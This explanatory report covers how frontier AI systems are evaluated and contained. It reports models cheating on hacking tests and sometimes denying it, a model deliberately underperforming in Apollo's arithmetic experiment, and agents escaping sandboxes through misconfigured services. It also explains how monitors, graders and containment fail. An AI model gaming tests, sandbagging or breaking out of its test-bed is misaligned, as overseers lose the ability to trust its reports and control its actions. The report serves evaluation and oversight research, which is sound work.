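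Evaluators first have to detect any cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor searched the records of hacking tests and found attempts to cheat by all five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 per cent. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so AISI concluded that training methods matter as well as ability.

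Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often did not mention it. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it says this will become harder to ensure as models improve.

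The best solution is to fix the fault that made cheating possible and run the task again. The second run can show whether the model can do the work honestly, which no scoring rule can establish from the original run. However, fixing and rerunning the task takes time, and the new version may no longer be comparable with the one older models attempted.

### Deliberate underperformance

A system might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's early account raised the possibility that someone could manipulate a system to fail particular tests. A developer might do this to avoid restrictions, or a model might do it without anyone intending it to.

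In 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a score above 50 per cent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The model answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent when it had a reason to do well. The experiment shows that a model can underperform strategically without being told to. But the documents gave the model an obvious reason to do so, so the result does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary tests.

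Outside such experiments, sandbagging is hard to distinguish from an ordinary low score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi noted that the Astra model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and worried that it might be sandbagging. He acknowledged that his worry came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores. Chance or a change in what the model refuses to do could explain a small drop equally well.

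Evaluators can look for patterns that lack of ability would not produce. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses should get about 25 right. It would get ten or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests, so such a score suggests that the model knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A model that fails easy questions but passes harder ones on the same subject also deserves a closer look. Neither check would catch a system that underperforms more carefully.

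Further training is a more direct approach. If a model already has an ability, a few worked examples may bring it out, while a model that lacks the ability should need many more. A sudden improvement suggests that the original score was too low. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the score was accurate, because the training may have been poor or the system may have resisted it.

Evaluators can also remove signs that reveal the purpose of a test, since a system that detects it is being evaluated may change its behaviour. They can compare the score with the system's performance on similar work outside the test. If doubt remains, they should choose containment as though the system had the ability being tested.

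A lack of visible misbehaviour is not necessarily reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat fairly openly and took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such signs, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, and they do not usually get that access in a test before release.

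### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a score only with enough information about how the evaluator obtained it. The report should state:

- **Version:** the exact model, and whether it is the one that the developer will release;
- **Tools and harness:** the instructions, software, memory, reasoning setting and internet access;
- **Budget:** the limits on time, tokens and money for each run, and how much the runs used;
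- **Attempts:** the number per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success;
- **Safeguards:** which filters and refusals were on or off;
- **Scoring:** how graders decided what counted as success, and how many runs involved cheating;
- **Known faults:** broken tasks, leaked answers, configuration mistakes and discarded runs.

A report that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy is more useful if it includes the test conditions. The model completed 12 of 12 runs with its cyber safeguards and internet access off, at a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run. The network had no security team, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the model extra access at the start. The reader would also need to know the harness and the maximum budget.

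The evaluator should also fix the scoring rule, and any threshold that will trigger a decision, before the test. Gekker and colleagues argue that people should settle disagreements about thresholds while designing an evaluation, not after they see the results. For example, if a safety policy had set a threshold of 40 hours, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it with cheating scored as failure and above it under either of the other two scoring rules.

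Readers also need to know what access the evaluator had and who could change the report. METR (2026) discloses both in its summary of Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR also states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether the model met the thresholds in Anthropic's policies.

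METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol was subject to a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

There is still no common format for reporting these details. Singapore AISI calls for shared standards that would let people compare results without hiding the differences between products. Individual organisations can start more simply, by labelling their own results clearly. When ARC Prize published Astra's two scores, it promised to show results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and label each one.

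## How can evaluators test a system more capable than they are?

A score means little unless the evaluator can tell which answers are right. In most tests someone can, because the person who set the task has solved it or can at least follow a solution. Judging answers gets harder as AI systems overtake the people who test them, one subject at a time. A system may be far ahead of its evaluator at finding software flaws and still behind at choosing a research question.

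Evaluators have to set tasks hard enough to reveal a system's limits, know the right answers, and recognise good answers reached by unexpected methods. They are already struggling with all three.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, so it needs tasks that take people a long time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had measured people's times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder reported in May that only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. The same month, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were well above that limit.

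Errors in the human completion times also distort the results for the best models. METR (2026) suggested that correcting these errors might reduce their 50 per cent time horizons by about 30 per cent, although any reduction from zero to 60 per cent was possible.

Long tasks are slow and expensive to add. Timing one person on a 16-hour task takes two working days, and the person may fail. Models may also become too capable for the longer tasks that METR added in November to measure their abilities.

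### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, out of an original 350. In the hardest tier, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

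AI systems helped to find these errors. In May, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and had people review them before it changed the scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier case, in which testing GPT-5.2 exposed two faulty problems that several models should have received credit for.

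SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, had similar trouble even though three experts had checked each of its 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

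- 35.5 per cent had tests that were too narrow and demanded one particular way of writing the solution;
- 18.8 per cent had tests that were too wide and checked for features the task description never mentioned;
- 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems is 82, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

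Some models did have inside knowledge, so at the top of the scale the benchmark was partly measuring memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's later history.

Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose that 16 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass. If a model solves 30 per cent of the sound tasks, the impossible ones account for about a fifth of its failures. If it solves 95 per cent of the sound tasks, they account for almost four fifths.

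Replacing the benchmark did not fix this. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement after a review of that benchmark too.

### Unexpected methods

An evaluator can reject a good solution when the tests are too narrow, as some are in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the task description. A programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail.

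An evaluator can also give too much credit for an unexpected method. According to The Decoder, some models passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying solutions from the projects' histories, which is cheating if the test is meant to measure programming.

Other cases are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. A human mathematician would be pleased to find such a paper, but the problem's author probably wanted to test something else. Epoch could see what the model had done, but an evaluator who cannot follow a solution may be unable to tell a new insight from a mistake in the question.

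### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system found it. The secret text in a capture-the-flag challenge is just as easy to check.

Mathematicians can extend this to proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. The problems are certainly hard enough, and Epoch needs no answer key because Lean can check the proofs. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total.

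The checker can confirm a proof only of the formal statement it is given, which may not match the original problem. Suppose a conjecture is about whole numbers greater than 1, but its formal version accidentally includes 0. A system could disprove the formal version by using 0 as a counterexample, and the checker would accept the proof even though the original conjecture was still unresolved. AI systems wrote the formal versions of 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch is still seeking expert review.

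Formalising a proof also adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, while a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code. Much of that code proved an advanced result that the written proof could cite. A system may therefore fail the benchmark because it ran out of money while formalising a correct proof.

A proof checker cannot settle most questions about safety. A computer can verify a particular proof despite the general limits on predicting what programs will do, but it cannot verify that a research plan is sensible or that a summary includes everything important.

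*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) begins to address such questions with a protocol for a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. The decision depends only on a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20 per cent for each of five independent checks, a false claim will pass all five at most about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). It is hard to show that the limit holds and that the checks are independent when the person doesn't understand the subject.

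### Planted facts and faults

An evaluator can also create ground truth, an independent way to know whether an answer is correct, by planting what the system has to find. Hiding a flaw in a program is usually easier than finding one, so the person who plants it can be less capable than the system looking for it. That person keeps the answer key outside the sandbox.

Evaluators can estimate how many genuine flaws a system misses by planting some of their own. Suppose they plant 20 flaws in a large program, and the system finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine flaws that nobody knew about. If the genuine flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the system has found about three quarters of them, and the program had about 40 genuine flaws in total. If the genuine flaws are harder to find, there are more than 40.

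Planted facts can also reveal cheating. An evaluator might put a distinctive wrong answer in a file that the system has no permission to open. If the system submits that answer, it almost certainly read the file.

The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble natural ones. A system could learn to recognise what evaluators typically plant and miss everything else. It might also infer from an obvious planted fault that it is being tested.

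### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a system that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, a model might be better at medical questions than the general public but worse than doctors. Members of the public supervise the model and try to get correct answers from it without doctors' help. Doctors then mark the answers, which shows how well the supervision method worked.

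*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Participants who could chat with an unreliable model answered questions better than the model alone or unaided participants did.

The experiment needs experts who are more capable than the system, and there are fewer of them as systems improve. It therefore cannot directly test the case evaluators worry about most, a system more capable than any expert. Developers have also been slow to use the oversight protocols that came out of this research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

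### Oversight across a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. Language models played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. The researchers compared the models' skill at each game with their general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker in general ability.

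| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. Success rates fell further against stronger systems.

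Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the total gap is 400 points. If the game favours neither side when the players are equally capable, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed about 6 per cent of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, while two steps both succeed 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). In this simple model, a chain helps only if preventing evasion is easier than evading, and it still fails often. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

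These figures suggest that oversight is difficult, but they are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were instructed to be deceptive and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Backdoor Code is the most useful game for evaluators because the model that hides the harmful behaviour must also supply an input that triggers it, so evaluators can run the program on that input to check whether the fault is real. More capable models produced more working faults, but these were not harder to spot. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that people would often find the faults obvious.

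### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. A judge who could not find the mistake in a long calculation may be able to confirm it once a debater points to the line.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether debate helps people judge which of two statements is true, using 507 participants across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single model argued for one answer (consultancy).

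Debate clearly helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not much better than a coin toss, and too low for an evaluator to use such a judge to mark an exam. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When similar-minded AI judges discussed the answer as a panel, those in a correct minority changed their minds more often than those in a mistaken minority.

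Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 per cent to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 per cent to 79 per cent. That drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger one. In the study, one model solved programming and logic problems, a critic argued for or against its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds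 of argument added almost nothing, so one independent critique may be enough. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator can check both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

Debaters may also try to win whether or not they are right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two models are told to work together to find the source of their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent with ordinary debate. The method assumes that the models are honest. Two copies of a deceptive system could agree on the same wrong answer, leaving the judge no disagreement to investigate.

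*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, considered it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in production. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the answers, but an agent's open-ended work often has no agreed answer.

### AI graders

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade answers or search records because people cannot read everything. METR, for example, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which a model may have cheated. Several people then review those runs.

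A grader that is usually right can still be misleading when most of the answers it grades are wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers to very hard questions, only 100 of them are right, and the grader misjudges 10 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers. It will accept 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
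|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Grader fails | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a system answers 10 per cent of a test's questions correctly, and the grader misjudges a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, the system will score 18 per cent and half of the passes will be false. If the system had answered half of the questions correctly, only a tenth of the same grader's passes would have been false. A grader that works well on an ordinary test may therefore be unreliable on the harder test that evaluators need for a very capable system.

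Adding another grader could help. If both graders have to pass an answer and their mistakes are independent, they pass 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so only a tenth of the passed answers are wrong. But if the second grader is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, half of the passed answers are still wrong.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the overall score. The grader passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones, so the true share of right answers is:

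(0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10

The correction does not reveal which passes are false. It also depends on error rates that evaluators have to measure on similar questions with known answers, and they lack such questions when the system knows more than anyone else.

The error rate can rise if a system learns which answers the grader tends to favour. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which AI judges tended to favour longer answers and their own work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help to build the evaluators and monitors that later oversee AI. A flaw in one model could then affect both the work being evaluated and the evaluation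 itself.

#### Rating one's own research

Anthropic's measurements of its own research show that AI graders are useful but hard to trust. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

Rating so much work without AI would be hard. But a Claude model may overrate work by another Claude model, or fail to notice where a person made the important decision. People at Anthropic also have an interest in the result, since the figure affects how outsiders see the company's progress and risks.

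The low February figure suggests that the grader rarely gave this rating by mistake. If it had wrongly given the rating to 10 per cent of the work that Claude did not lead, the February total would have been about 10 per cent or more. Grader mistakes are therefore unlikely to account for most of the August figure, unless Anthropic changed the grader between the two months or Claude's newer work looks more independent than it is.

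Anthropic could test the ratings by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's verdicts. If they examined 200 pieces of work that Claude rated as led by Claude and disagreed about 20, then probably between 6 and 14 per cent of such ratings are wrong, assuming the researchers are right. They would also need to sample the other ratings to find Claude-led work that the grader missed.

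With AI graders, people have to judge only a sample of the work instead of all of it. This saves a lot of effort as long as people can judge the sample reliably. Once they can't, evaluators again face work they can't reliably judge, and they also have an extra model whose errors are unknown.

### Extrapolating from weaker systems

If evaluators can't measure a new system directly, they can estimate its ability from the trend among earlier systems. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating prevented a robust measurement of its time horizon.

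Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on which part of the trend evaluators use. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, those rates would give about 44, 83 or 206 hours a year later. The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's older suite and a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR corrected an error in its method in March, after publishing these figures.

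An evaluator choosing containment should plan for the higher end of such a range, and even that may be too low if the next system improves suddenly. Evaluators can also infer little from a trend in ability about how a system tends to behave, since a model can become more capable without becoming more or less honest.

### Testing the method where the truth is known

Evaluators can measure the error rate of a grader, a debate or a monitor only on cases where they know the correct answer. They can therefore test their method on an easier problem that resembles the hard one. Aerospace engineers do something similar when they test parts of a rocket in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before a launch. These tests show how well the engineers' methods work, which is often easier to measure than the safety of the finished rocket.

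For example, developers might want to know whether a model they have trained to be honest will stay honest on questions nobody can check. They can train it only on questions that a ten-year-old could check and then test it on questions that require a doctorate. They have the answers to both sets, so they can see whether the model stays honest on the harder questions.

Evaluators can test a monitor in a similar way. One team trains a model to delete a particular file without getting caught, while the monitor's operators don't know which file it is. Afterwards, the first team only has to check whether the file is still there and compare the result with the monitor's alerts. The exercise takes place in a sandbox with a worthless file.

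The gap between a child's questions and a specialist's may differ from the gap between a specialist's questions and those that only a superhuman system can answer. Testing a method on many subjects and several sizes of gap gives stronger evidence. A method whose accuracy falls steadily as the gap grows is a poor choice for an even larger gap. Developers could also tune a method to the known cases, so the people who choose the cases should keep some secret.

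## How can anyone know that a test-bed works?

Evaluators have to test a test-bed because its actual configuration may differ from the one they declared. In January 2026, one of Irregular's tests of Claude had an open internet connection, although Claude was told in its prompts that it had no access, and Anthropic did not find out about the connection until August.

### Measuring the real configuration

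The basic check compares what the sandbox allows with the evaluator's list of the tools, credentials and network routes that the agent should have. A small program runs inside the sandbox, under the agent's user account, and tries to use them. It should try permitted connections as well as forbidden ones. If it tried only forbidden ones, a temporary network fault could block them all, and the sandbox would pass even if its restrictions didn't work.

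The program also has to try every kind of route to the internet. In the escape of 20 September 2026, OpenAI found that a model in training had gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. A check that only tried to open web pages would probably have missed that route.

Raftari recommends measuring the connections again during the run, since settings can change.

Evaluators can check their monitors by staging violations. For example, they can send a forbidden request from the sandbox to a server they own and time how long the warning takes to reach a person.

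### Rehearsing a shutdown

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off-switch. A shutdown rehearsal should also include stopping any programs the agent has started and cancelling its credentials.

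People respond much more slowly than the switch. OpenAI allows 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so a harmful run could continue for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's harmful package in roughly that time. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time an agent needs to cause harm with the total time for the alert, decision and shutdown. If the harm comes first, the evaluator needs a barrier that prevents the action.

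Rehearsals can also test the people who approve an agent's actions. Raftari proposes slipping forbidden requests in among the ordinary ones and measuring how many the reviewers reject.

### Attacking the boundary

A configuration check finds only the faults that someone thought to look for. To find others, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines extend these attacks to every service a model could reach during training, including the store of saved web pages. The guidelines recommend attacking with versions of the model saved partway through training, which should be close in ability to the system the test-bed has to contain.

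Models from one developer may share blind spots, and a model might not perform at its full ability. Outside specialists bring different methods and have less reason to overlook an awkward result, but they need to see more than the sandbox. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that inspecting only one component can lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole organisation. For example, an inspector who had looked only at OpenAI's containers in June 2026 could have missed the package service through which the agents got out.

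### Checking again after a change

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding should lapse automatically when any of its assumptions stops being true. They recommend periodic deep inspections, automatic monitoring of settings, and a review after any major change or serious incident.

In July 2026, agents escaped the test environment a day after OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt package service. OpenAI was more careful after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments.

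Raftari would allow a restart only after the evaluator had addressed the cause of a failure, not just the last weakness the agents used, and had attacked the repaired boundary under supervision. Part of the cause in July was a shared service with outside access, which the rebuilt version still had.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a test-bed completes *n* runs without a failure. If every run has the same chance *p* of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

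(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large number of runs, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a thousand. The true rate may be much lower, but the evaluator can't tell that from the clean runs alone.

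One in a thousand is still a high rate for a large developer. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and at that rate about 141 of them would have failed. An evaluator would need about 423,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that a programme of this size should expect no more than one failure. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit from one in a thousand to about one in 630.

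The runs may not be independent either. Suppose the 3,000 runs came in 30 batches of 100, and the runs in each batch shared a package service. A fault in the service could affect a whole batch, so in the worst case the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and a bound of about 10 per cent.

Monitors can also miss failures, so a clean record doesn't prove that none happened. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it left out some transcripts. An evaluator can plant violations to measure how often the monitors miss them. If the monitors catch all 60 planted violations, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 5 per cent of violations of that kind (3/60).

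#### Why the bound lapses for a more capable system

The failure rate depends on the system under test as well as the test-bed. Suppose the boundary has a flaw that takes great skill to find. An older system finds it in one run in 100,000, so it has a 97 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without an escape. A stronger system finds it in one run in 50, so it would escape about 60 times in 3,000 runs. An evaluator could not predict this from the older system's clean record. An upper limit on the failure rate inferred from clean runs also stops applying if the evaluator gives the same model better tools, more time or harder tasks.

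Some of the evidence gathered for an old model still applies to a new one. If a check shows that a network filter blocks a particular address, the filter will block it for the new model too, unless the model finds a way to change or bypass the filter. But the old model's failure to escape doesn't show that the new one will also fail, so the evaluator has to repeat the escape tests.

Supervised escape tests provide evidence in fewer runs than ordinary use does. If a system tries to escape in one ordinary run out of 50, 3,000 runs contain about 60 attempts. An evaluator who asks the system to escape can observe 60 attempts in 60 runs, provided the system tries as hard when asked as it does on its own.

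### A proposed programme of experiments

Clean runs show how often a test-bed fails but not which safeguards make it work. Raftari proposes a reproducible programme of experiments to find out. The experiments would run in a simulated company with invented employees, planted flaws and decoy internet sites, but no route to a real public system.

The programme would reproduce two ways that tests failed in 2026. In some experiments, the network is sealed but has weaknesses that an agent could combine to get out. In others, the agent is told in its prompt that it is offline, but it can reach a decoy network. The agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it.

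Raftari would vary five factors:

- whether the task has a solution;
- how much time and computing power the agent has;
- how many kinds of tool it can use;
- whether separate runs can share information;
- whether the declared environment matches the real one.

The evaluators would test these factors in combination, because some may be dangerous only together. For example, an impossible task might pose little danger when given to an isolated agent, but a lot when given to agents that can exchange notes.

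The experiments would start with a container, written instructions about scope, a package proxy and ordinary logs. Evaluators would then add safeguards one at a time and in combination. They would measure unauthorised actions, escapes, how long it took to detect and stop them, and the agent's success at its task. Some control tasks would permit internet access, and in others the right response would be to give up immediately. These control tasks would show whether a safeguard prevents escapes only by stopping almost everything.

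Evaluators would publish the stopping conditions before the experiments. Raftari lists six warning signs: repeated failure, probing of the boundary, unexpected outside contact, communication between runs, a change in privileges, and a loss of monitoring. The evaluators would combine these to estimate the chance that the agent is about to cross the boundary. Above one threshold they would pause the run for an independent review, and above a higher one the software would block the action and end all related runs. They would also test how often the thresholds stopped harmless runs or missed harmful ones.

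Nobody has yet tested the programme, and Raftari acknowledges that the risk formula is uncalibrated. The experiments would be better at comparing safeguards than at proving that any of them is very reliable. If each of the five factors has two settings, there are 32 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 640 runs. A combination with no failures in its 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

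Raftari states that the framework's additional safeguards would not be worth their complexity if conventional controls worked equally well at a lower cost.

### Writing down a containment argument

A containment argument sets out, before a run, what the evaluator claims about the test-bed, the evidence for the claim and the assumptions that connect the two. For example, an evaluator planning 500 runs might write:

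- **Claim:** the agent cannot send data outside the test network;
- **Evidence:** every forbidden connection failed this morning, and the same model failed to escape in 300 supervised attempts;
- **Assumptions:** the model tried its hardest, the runs cannot communicate, and nobody changes the filter;
- **Expiry:** the argument lapses if the model, its tools or a shared service changes.

Writing the argument down makes its weakness obvious. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts show only that the agent's success rate is at most about 1 per cent. If it tried once in each of the 500 runs, it could still escape about five times. The evaluator has to gather more evidence, make a weaker claim or improve the boundary, which is easier to accept before spending money on the run.

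A safety case is the same kind of argument, made about a whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes applying safety cases to development as well, including training, so they can cover a model that the developer may never release.

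In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring such documents before frontier training runs continue, and published guidelines for them. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, tracking whether models recognise tests, and pausing a run automatically if a serious alert requires it. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

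Under the guidelines, several senior managers would also review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. A veto is stronger than a majority vote because one sceptic can stop the run. But the reviewers named in the report all work for the developer and may share its interest in continuing.

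In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought developers who fully implemented it would be far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. Outsiders can't judge their quality unless they can read them or someone independent examines them.

### How much access do outside evaluators get?

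An outside evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | When it might be suitable |
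|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal: the system's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and train the model further | Substantial: the developer's test methods and sample sizes | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | See and change all internal activity, and design new kinds of training | Comprehensive: full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

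Deeper access can reveal behaviour that is too rare to observe directly. Suppose a model begins its reply with a particular forbidden command once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who can only read outputs would need about 30,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate how likely the command is without waiting for it to appear, but only for commands the evaluator thinks to check.

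The extra access also makes leaks more damaging. Someone who can see token probabilities may work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work on site, and closing accounts automatically when the evaluation finishes.

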